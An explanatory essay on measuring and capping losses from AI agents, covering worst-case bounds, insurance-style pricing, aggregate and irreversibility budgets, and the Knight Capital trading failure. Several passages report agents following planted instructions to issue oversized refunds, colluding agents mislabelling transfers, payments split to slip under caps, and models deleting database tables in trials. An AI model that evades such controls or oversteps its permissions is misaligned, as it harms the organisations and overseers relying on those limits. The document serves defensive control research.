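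Counting the lost orders at their full price is cautious, because the shop could probably rebuild many of them from payment records and confirmation emails, as Crane helped the car rental firms to do. But the shop has never rehearsed this, so it shouldn't lower the estimate for orders it might recover.

In another respect the $60,000 is too low, because it assumes that an alarm wakes an engineer as soon as the website goes down. If the agent deletes the database at 10 p.m. and nobody notices until 6 a.m., the outage lasts eight hours longer and costs another $16,000. An alarm for a missing database is easy to set up, but wrong refunds look much like correct ones and may go unnoticed all night. The exposure window can therefore differ between two actions by the same agent.

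The agent could also make the refunds first and delete the database afterwards. With the refund cap and a working alarm, the bound for the whole night is $70,000, and the database accounts for $60,000 of it. Tightening the refund cap further would lower the bound only a little, much less than giving the agent a credential that can read and add orders but can't delete the database.

If the agent can also delete the backups, the $60,000 figure no longer holds, because the shop could lose its whole order history and the calculation puts no limit on what that would cost. Srivastava would have the assessor record that no estimate is possible, because a blank entry is easy to mistake for zero. Keeping the backups where the agent can't delete them reduces the possible loss and makes it possible to calculate again.

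These figures also depend on the cap working. Srivastava uses an invented refund agent to show how to test one. Notes planted in the agent's reading material lead it to attempt an oversized refund in 3 of 20 tests, so the model's judgement can't serve as the limit. Testers then send 25 oversized refunds directly to the payment system's check. It blocks them all, but with so few attempts the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% that the fictional company will tolerate for a small trial. After an independent team repeats the test with a stronger check and 60 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 6%.

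That calculation suits a safeguard that fails at random, such as a tired reviewer. A fixed rule that blocks a refund today will almost certainly block an identical one tomorrow, so engineers learn more by testing other ways the agent could pay out money, such as a tool that issues gift cards.

The bound helps the owner check whether the shop could survive the worst case, though it doesn't forecast what the agent will do. It can seem too pessimistic to be useful, since employers hire many people who could ruin the company in an afternoon. If the shop could survive a $70,000 loss, the owner can reasonably decide using the expected loss and the stress estimate. If it couldn't, the owner should narrow a permission first.

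### Probability, severity and blast radius

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt they would fail to recover, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, adapt this to agents:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

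The blast radius here is how much the action can reach, such as the number of records, accounts or dollars. Severity is the damage to each of them remaining after recovery. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the share that can be recovered by multiplying the chance of detecting the problem in time by the chance of repairing it once detected.

Suppose a shop's agent has a 9.5% chance of sending faulty invoices to 500 customers during a job, and each wrong invoice costs $50 to sort out. The shop has a 90% chance of noticing in time and an 80% chance of then fixing the problem, so on average it recovers 72% of the damage. Severity is the remaining 28% of $50, or $14 per invoice, and the expected harm is 0.095 × $14 × 500, or about $670.

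This is an average, so it doesn't show the largest possible harm. To get a bound from the same figures, the shop would assume that the mistake happens and that its untested repair fails, which gives $25,000.

The formula gets even the average loss wrong if someone estimates each factor separately, because the factors tend to rise together. Suppose that on 99 nights out of 100, an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake costing $100. On the other night, an attacker is at work, and the agent has a 50% chance of a mistake costing $10,000. The average probability is 1.49% and the average cost of a mistake is $199, which multiply to about $3 a night. The true expected loss is about $51 a night, nearly all of it from the night of the attack.

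Nagaraj and Lee found the same effect in their simulation. An attacker was involved in 3% of sessions, and in those sessions the agent was more likely to do harm, the harm spread further and the company recovered less of the loss. Multiplying the averages of these three factors gave an expected loss of $838, but the actual average was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. These figures depend on the settings they chose, but whatever the settings, an assessor should estimate the three factors separately for ordinary sessions and for attacks, then combine the results.

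### Does risk grow faster than the length of a run?

The probability in the formula depends on how long the agent works. If each step has the same chance *h* of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is:

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

If *h* is 0.1%, Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives this probability as 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200, which is slightly less than double. This contradicts their statement that when *h* is small, doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly", which would mean that it more than doubles.

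This is true for any constant *h* above zero. Let *q* be the chance of getting through *T* steps without harm. The chance of harm is 1 − *q* in *T* steps and 1 − *q*² in twice as many. Since 1 − *q*² equals (1 − *q*)(1 + *q*), and 1 + *q* is less than 2, the probability can't double. In the formula, a run with two harmful actions counts the same as a run with one. The expected number of harmful actions does double, from 0.1 to 0.2, in proportion to the length of the run.

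Risk could grow faster than run length if each step were riskier in a longer run. In this example, *h* would only have to rise from 0.1% to about 0.106% when the number of steps doubles. Researchers don't yet know whether this happens with harmful actions. Most of the evidence is on the related question of how an agent's chance of failing a task changes as the task gets longer.

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate would then halve each time the task's length increased by a fixed amount. Later analyses suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord adopted that view in 2026.

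*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind these analyses can't settle the matter. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Agents will complete 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. An analyst who treated the tasks as equally difficult would conclude that the failure rate fell from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, even though it stayed constant within each task.

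Zhao also ran four experiments in which two models did the same kind of task at two lengths. The models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the task had twice as many steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. This somewhat supports the idea that risk grows faster than run length, since an agent with a longer job may be less reliable from the start. But the tasks were artificial, and a wrong answer isn't necessarily a harmful action.

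The damage can also grow faster than the length of the run for a reason unrelated to the model. If an agent works unwatched for twice as long, it may set twice as many wrong prices, and each may stay on the website for twice as long, so the loss could be four times as large.

Nagaraj and Lee's claim may therefore be right in some cases, but their formula doesn't support it. If the chance of harm per step is constant, splitting one run of 200 steps into two runs of 100 doesn't by itself prevent any harmful actions. The benefit comes from what a reviewer catches or repairs between the two runs.

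### What an insurer might charge

An insurer needs an expected loss for each job plus a margin for unusually bad ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes trace-economic underwriting, which calculates both from the trace, the record of what the agent did.

The method gives each action a score for irreversibility between 0 and 1. Reading a file scores 0, sending an external message 0.8, completing a financial transaction 0.9 and permanently deleting something 1. Editing a file scores only 0.1 if earlier versions are saved. The method multiplies the irreversibility score by a weighted sum of four other scores, which measure how much the action affects, how uncertain it is, when in the job it happens, and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. An action that scores 0 for irreversibility therefore adds nothing to the risk.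 Another formula combines the scores for the whole job into a probability of loss.

In the paper's worked example, an agent fixes a fault in how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. Updating the database without a trial run raises the estimated probability of loss from 5.9% to 22.6%, which falls to 22.1% after a final check. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is higher, at $12,324, because it also includes a 5% margin, a $50 administration fee and 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

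The price depends on fine details of the scoring. The stated method gives extra weight to the average of the worst fifth of the actions, which would be two out of ten, but the example uses only the single worst action. Following the stated method would give a probability of about 13% and an expected loss of about $3,800.

The data on losses are a more serious weakness. No insurer has a history of settled claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues assigned the dollar amounts by scenario. They compared the scale of these amounts with 31 public losses from related fields, ranging from an $812 remedy for wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot to a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payment company. These cases show that losses of many sizes occur, but not how often an agent would cause losses of each size.

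Xu and colleagues' main result comes from simulated jobs, where prices based on traces were wrong by an average of $569 per job, compared with $17,700 for a single flat price. The software first picked each job's true probability of failure, then generated the agent's actions from it, so a method that used those actions was almost certain to do well. In real coding jobs, the risk score was only modestly better than chance at identifying failures (0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which the researchers treat as support for their labelling rules but not for the size of the losses.

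Xu and colleagues present the results as a way to compare policies rather than as final insurance rates. The tail component of the premium depends on an assumed distribution of losses, so Srivastava's rule would exclude it. The irreversibility scores are easier to defend. A shop could use them to decide which actions to examine first without accepting any of the dollar amounts.

### Harms with no agreed price

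Giving every read a score of zero makes sense for data loss, since reading a file doesn't damage it, but it makes less sense for privacy. An agent that opens the payroll folder and repeats a salary to the wrong person causes harm that nobody can undo. The method can assign a harm score to the message that passes the information on, but it treats the access itself as risk-free. Yet when Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 public security incidents by type, 93.1% involved exposed private data or secrets.

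An engineer can still calculate a bound for disclosure by counting records instead of dollars. If the shop's agent can read 40,000 customer records and send email, the bound is 40,000 records, with a note of what they contain. The engineer subtracts nothing for recovery, and how long the exposure lasts may hardly matter, since the agent could send the whole list in one message.

Some consequences of a leak can be measured in money, such as the shop's legal fees, its fines and the cost of notifying customers. But these costs may be small even when the harm to a customer is severe. Most people would barely notice if a shop leaked their address, but the leak could be fatal for someone hiding from a violent partner.

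Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between a dollar, an exposed customer record and a broken regulation, and that choosing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They treat harm as a list of separate quantities, each with its own limit. Srivastava also rejects converting non-financial harms into money and adding them to financial losses. In Srivastava's method, the assessor estimates how likely a harm is to reach a stated level, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment.

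An organisation that refuses to put a price on injury or death still has to decide how much to spend on preventing them. A hospital that rejects a slightly safer agent because it costs $10 million more has judged that the extra safety is worth less than that. Governments put a money value on reducing the risk of death when they decide which roads to improve. Stating such a value openly lets other people challenge it. But when harms and savings are combined into a single total, savings in wages can make a serious injury look acceptable. Separate limits on each kind of harm prevent this, and an organisation can still compare costs when it decides how strict each limit should be.

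Estimates of injury should include indirect effects, just as estimates of financial loss do. An agent that can only edit a hospital's medication orders can still injure a patient, because a nurse may give the dose it entered. If it can edit the orders for a ward of 30 people, the upper bound is 30 deaths. The hospital could lower this bound by having separate software reject dangerous doses, provided the agent can't change or bypass the check.

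A limit on how often such harm may happen must account for how often the agent acts. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which an irreversible catastrophe is allowed in at most one session in 1,000. They point out that a company with a million sessions a year could have 1,000 catastrophes a year and still be within the limit. In their simulation, human review alone would leave about 660 a year. They conclude that the company should make the action impossible rather than try to make it rare.

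## How can the total loss be kept under a set limit?

To keep total losses under a limit, software has to add up the possible loss from every action and refuse any action that would push the total over the limit. A cap on each action doesn't limit the total, because one agent can repeat an action and many agents can act at once. US stockbrokers have had to keep running totals of this kind since 2011. Researchers have proposed similar systems for AI agents but have tried them only in simulations and small experiments.

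### Six tools

The shop whose agent issues refunds overnight could use six tools, which act at different moments:

| Tool | When it acts | What it bounds at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap per action** | Before each refund | Any one refund, at $200 |
| **Rate limit** | Before each refund | The number of refunds, at 60 an hour |
| **Delayed execution** | Between the request and the payment | Nothing, unless someone checks the queue |
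| **Undo or compensating action** | After the payment | The part of the loss that the shop can recover |
| **Automatic stop** | After a warning sign | Losses from that point on |
| **Aggregate limit** | Before each refund | All refunds in a period, at $5,000 a day |

Together, the cap and the rate limit still allow $12,000 an hour, so the total depends on how long the agent runs. Only the aggregate limit bounds the total directly, and its effect depends on the period it covers. Because the shop's limit resets at midnight, the agent can pay out $10,000 in one night. If the payment system counted the previous 24 hours instead, the agent could pay out at most $5,000 in a night. Even then, an agent that wrongly paid out $4,900 a day would stay under the limit and cost the shop $147,000 in 30 days. The owner might therefore add a monthly limit of $40,000, a little above the usual $30,000 of refunds.

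*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends nesting limits, with a sandbox innermost, then restrictions on files and networks, then rate limits, and a budget cap outermost. The outer layers are meant to limit actions that are safe individually but dangerous together.

### Holding actions back

A delay helps because people can stop a payment before the money leaves instead of having to recover it later. If the shop held overnight refunds until 9 a.m., a manager could read the list and cancel the wrong ones, and the agent couldn't lose anything overnight. But some customers would wait eleven hours for their money.

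Software can also hold an action and release it automatically once the rest of the job has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The paper's system makes the reservations at once because it can cancel them later, although the hotel may charge a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

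In a test of 500 jobs that failed partway through and should therefore have sent no email, the system that held emails back sent none. A system that relied on compensating actions sent 400, and one that restored the agent to an earlier checkpoint and tried again sent 200. These rates depend on the mix of failures, since the compensating system let the email out in four of the five kinds of failure tested. The test still shows that a compensating action can't recall an email.

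Holding actions back depends on labelling them correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email, 300 of the 500 messages went out. A job with two irreversible actions is also a problem, because the first may succeed and the second fail. Their system checks only that the job has completed properly, so it would still release an email with the wrong contents.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole task before anything leaves the system. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon tracks which results went into the message and blocks it if the secret could have influenced the contents. In the researchers' tests, it stopped all 45 risky jobs before they did any harm,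 while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Cordon can undo only local changes, so it cannot recall a message that it released by mistake.

### Undoing actions and stopping the agent

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. It recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it, so that someone who later finds a bad record can also find the payments and messages that relied on it.

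When an action can't be fully undone but the remaining loss is bounded, someone can set money aside to cover it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, built a prototype of this on a test blockchain network. A bond pays the injured party if the action goes wrong, which changes who bears the loss but doesn't reduce it. The scheme excludes leaks, irreversible transfers and physical effects because nobody can credibly measure the damage in advance. It requires a hard block or an approval for those.

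An automatic stop limits the loss to whatever happens before it takes effect. The shop's agent can pay out up to $200 a minute, so a stop that takes half an hour to react allows a loss of up to $6,000. A stop triggered by the number of payments can act within seconds, but one triggered by customer complaints may take days. The stop also has to cancel any refunds already in the queue, or money will keep leaving after the agent has stopped.

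### The irreversibility budget

The shop has one agent and one kind of payment, so its running total is simple. A large company may have hundreds of agents that buy, sell, delete and sign things, and a cancelled draft order is much less serious than a signed contract. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose charging each action for the loss that would remain after every refund and repair. Software that the agent can't change does this in four steps:

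1. It identifies the type of action from the tool and the request. The agent can't supply its own label, and an unfamiliar action gets the most expensive type that matches.
2. It prices the action at a high quantile of the remaining loss. At the 95th percentile, the actual loss should exceed the price only one time in 20.
3. It checks three ledgers, for the agent, the workflow and the whole organisation. If all three have room, it reserves the price in each of them at once. If any of them doesn't, it refuses the action or refers it to a person.
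4. It confirms the charge when the action goes through, or returns the reserved sum if the agent cancels the action or the organisation recovers the loss.

Suppose an agent wants to place a $15,000 order with a supplier. If the deal goes wrong, the company recovers 75% of the money on average, so the average loss is $3,750. The 95th-percentile loss is 52%, or $7,800, and the software counts this larger amount against the company's loss budget. If $10,000 of the budget is left and two agents propose such an order at the same moment, the software reserves $7,800 for the first order and refuses the second because only $2,200 remains. Without the reservation, both agents could see $10,000 available and both orders could go through.

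A person can still approve the second order. The software then counts it against a separate allocation, so the budget stays the same, and records that someone accepted the extra risk.

### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the organisation would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. For most of the simulated day, the agents bought rarely and independently. Then a supplier's price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once. With the settings used, the agents would propose about 125 orders during the short surge and about 24 in the rest of the day.

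With only individual caps and rate limits, the total exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, even though every order was within its own limits. The total averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. The caps were adequate for ten agents, but the total reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or $12 million, with 1,000. The exact multiples depend on the settings, but the total would grow in any fleet where the company adds agents without lowering their caps.

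The company could instead divide the $250,000 equally, giving each agent $5,000. The charge for a typical order is $7,800, so no agent could place one, even on a quiet day when most of the money was unused. A shared budget avoids this by letting one agent use what the others don't need.

The shared budget kept the total loss within the tolerance in all 300 runs. Losses averaged 48% of the tolerance because the software counted 52 cents against the budget for every dollar spent, while the average loss was 25 cents per dollar. This margin was not enough to double the budget safely. With twice the budget, up to a third of runs exceeded the tolerance.

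However, the software let through only 14% of routine orders during the surge, compared with all of them before it. Once the budget was spent, it also refused ordinary orders until the next period. The simulation counts losses from purchases but not from refusals, even though an agent that can't buy during a price rise may have to pay more later or run out of stock. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra orders in each period raised the share of later orders that went through to 93%, but added $75,000 of exposure. Giving each workflow its own budget also helped when one misbehaved, raising the amount of work its neighbour could do from 48% to 89%.

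Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested an automatic stop that halted all the agents once observed losses reached $250,000. With no delay in observing losses, the total ended only 3% over the tolerance, so a slightly lower trigger could nearly have fixed the problem. With a delay of 50 steps, as long as the whole surge, the total reached 2.2 times the tolerance. The second result is more realistic because few businesses learn instantly how much of a bad order they will recover.

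### Wrong prices and related losses

The ledger can guarantee that the total of the prices stays within the budget, but it can't guarantee that actual losses do unless the prices are right. When every price was half what it should have been, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed it. When prices were four times too high, the software allowed only 5% of the proposed spending. Setting prices too high is expensive but obvious, so it is the better mistake to start with. Correct labels matter as much as correct prices. When colluding agents labeled final transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

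Losses are harder to limit when they share a cause. If each order goes wrong for its own reasons, many small losses offset a few large ones, and the total stays near the average. If one cause affects many orders, this offsetting can fail. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran a version in which the price alert also made orders harder to cancel, so the company recovered 25% of its money instead of 75%. It lost an average of 75 cents on each dollar but had reserved only 52. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed room to spare. Raising prices for the surge fixed this only if the software detected it almost immediately. A delay of five steps in a 50-step surge left 39% of runs over the limit, and a delay of ten steps was no better than not detecting the surge at all.

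The evidence on related behaviour comes from 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. Which outside action an agent took depended far more on the task than on the agent. When agents doing different jobs met the same planted instruction, 84% of them on average took the same outside action. This is good evidence that agents act alike in the same situation, which a shared ledger is designed to handle. The ledger breaks down when recoveries fail together, and these results aren't evidence that they do.

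Pricing at a quantile can also understate risk even when losses are unrelated. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise costs nothing. The loss is zero in 96% of cases, so the action's price at the 95th percentile is zero and the budget never blocks it. Yet an agent that takes it 100 times has a 98% chance of at least one $1 million loss. Pricing by the average of the worst 5% of cases would charge $800,000 each time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this second measure adds up more reliably, and say their scheme doesn't depend on the one they chose. But the choice matters a great deal for rare, severe losses, which an organisation most needs to limit and which the 95th percentile can miss.

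### The Actuarial Action Interface

A second scheme is based on insurance. *Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) proposes the Actuarial Action Interface, which sorts actions into seven classes and gives each one a safe substitute. The organisation sets aside reserve capital, which limits how much risk its agents may take on. If an action would need more than the remaining reserve, the software carries out the substitute instead.

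| Class | Example | Safe substitute |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | View an order | None needed; runs without charge |
| **Adding** | Save an internal note | None needed; runs without charge |
| **Small payment** | Issue a coupon below a set cap | None needed; runs without charge |
| **Changing** | Update an address | Show the change without making it |
| **Destroying** | Delete a table | Log the proposal |
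| **Large payment** | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
| **Outside commitment** | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

An action that fits several classes goes into the one that is hardest to insure. A supplier payment that also commits the company to a deal therefore counts as an outside commitment, whatever the amount paid.

The agent never holds a credential for the real systems. It proposes an action, and the software calculates a charge, which is an estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than its substitute, plus a safety margin. If the reserve covers the charge, the software deducts it and issues a token that permits only that action. Before the action runs, the software checks that neither the action nor the relevant data has changed since then. It doesn't return the charges for actions that succeed, so the reserve shrinks as the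 agent works.

The guarantee rests on a simple sum. Suppose the chance that an action's loss exceeds its charge is at most *α*₁ for the first action, *α*₂ for the second, and so on. The chance that this happens at least once is no more than

*α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*ₙ

If no loss exceeds its charge, total losses can't exceed total charges. For 100 actions and an overall risk of 5%, each charge may be too low at most 0.05% of the time. This limit holds even if the losses are related, provided each charge is right for the circumstances at that moment, which is a demanding condition. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a figure of 0.05% would take about 6,000 cases with no excess loss. Chen has not yet tested whether the charges meet the condition.

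### Results in four settings

Chen tried the scheme on database work, a simulated refund desk, and recorded conversations between agents and customers of a shop and an airline. For the database work, Chen replayed three models' proposals from 360 runs with different amounts of reserve. With 5,250 units, no charged action ran and nothing was lost. With 6,250, the average loss was $227. With 6,500, the reserve could cover deleting a table, and agents did something destructive in 53% of runs. The average loss rose to $947, close to the average of about $1,075 with no limit.

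Reserve capital therefore works as a threshold for large actions. An organisation with enough reserve to cover the deletion of a table has agreed to let an agent delete one. In the airline conversations, the estimated loss also jumped, from 25 to 356, when the reserve was raised from 500 to 750 units, which was enough to cover bookings.

The best evidence that pricing is worth using comes from the refund desk's five invented cases. Losses there include the cost of refusing legitimate refunds, so a system can't do well by blocking everything. A simple cap on each action allowed 75% of the agents' authority (a measure that gives riskier actions more weight), with an average loss of $287. The priced version allowed 77%, with an average loss of $147. Five cases are too few to show how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

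Chen reports that the reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for databases, a 22-fold difference. But Chen also says that the database runs never reached half. Either way, the reserve needed for one kind of work is a poor guide to the reserve needed for another.

In a small live trial, three models worked on a real database with two clean-up tasks that could go wrong. With a reserve of 500 units, the scheme prevented the loss in all 30 runs. This shows that the gate worked, but it is little evidence about the charges themselves, since those for the harmful actions were far above 500 units. After a refusal, the models proposed an average of 1 to 2.5 more charged actions. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five.

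### Can small payments add up unnoticed?

Under the original rules, several small actions can give away an amount that the software would refuse as a single action. With a cap of $50, a $500 refund carries a charge of 675 units, and the software refuses it if the reserve is 500. Ten $50 coupons also give away $500 but carry no charge. Chen found this gap in a stress test and changed the rules to close it.

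The new rule adds up what one customer receives from one merchant over a period. If *E* is the total so far, the combined charge is

Φ(*E*) = 1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below 50

and each payment costs the increase in Φ that it causes. The first coupon is free and each of the next nine costs 75, for a total of 675. Splitting the refund gains nothing, because the increases always add up to the charge for the final total, however many payments there are. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves this for any rule of the same form.

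The rule still lets some of the money out, because a reserve of 500 covers seven coupons, worth $350, before the eighth takes the charge to 525. The software therefore also calculates the total charge for a set of related payments before the first one runs, and in this case refuses all ten. That works if the agent submits the coupons together, but an agent that decides on each coupon separately, after a new complaint, could still give the customer $350.

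A more serious gap is that the total covers only one customer at a time. If a faulty update makes the agent send a $50 coupon to each of 1,000 customers, the shop loses $50,000 and the charge is zero. Chen acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover splitting across sessions, companies or other agents, and suggests combining the totals of parties under common control. That would catch one fraudster with many accounts, but not a faulty update that affects 1,000 unconnected customers. The shop could count all its customers together, but then every coupon after the first would use 75 units of the reserve, and routine goodwill gestures would soon exhaust it. A plain daily limit on the value of all coupons would be simpler and would have no free allowance to exploit.

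The irreversibility budget handles split payments better because no class of payment is exempt from it. In a test where agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, individual caps let the full amount through, while the budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces were.

### Limits on stock trading

Finance has the longest experience with limits of this kind. A broker's computers can send thousands of orders a second, and each order that a stock exchange fills is a binding trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) to limit the resulting exposure.

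The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, either for the customer's total or for the broker's own. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they seem to be duplicates. The price and size limits must apply to single orders or to orders over a short period, which addresses the splitting of a large order into smaller ones. These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them. The broker reviews the system every year, and its chief executive certifies that it complies.

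Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, was subject to this rule when it lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, as part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. A technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new software switched it on. The old code no longer counted how much of an order it had filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became over 4 million trades.

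The account where Knight's unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million position limit, but no software checked outgoing orders against that limit. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second and reached about $6.65 billion. Knight lost about 7% of their value. The same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

Knight's staff were watching, as Crane was at PocketOS, and senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It gave no alarms and didn't display the limits, so anyone using it had to know them already. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for halting the trading software, so its engineers looked for the fault while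 orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then developed the same fault.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule had been in force for about a year at the time of the incident, and Knight's reviewers had concluded that the company complied. They had checked that the existing controls worked as intended, but not what would happen if the trading software itself failed.

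### Using an aggregate limit today

Shares have a market price, so brokers can value every position in dollars. Most users of agents lack this advantage. Neither the irreversibility budget nor the Actuarial Action Interface has a comparable source of prices, and neither paper reports any use in a live business. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler describe their work as a feasibility study, and Chen lists a production trial among the next steps.

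An organisation can start by limiting quantities that software can already count, such as dollars paid, messages sent or customer records read. Such a limit counts a refundable dollar the same as one that can't be recovered, so it stops more useful work than necessary. In the purchasing simulation, a budget with correct prices allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a limit on face value. However, a wrong estimate of a recovery rate can't make a limit on face value fail.

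Some actions risk too large a loss to share a budget with other actions. A budget large enough to cover the $60,000 loss of the shop's orders database would also let the agent pay out $60,000 in refunds, so the owner should instead give the agent a credential that can't delete the database.
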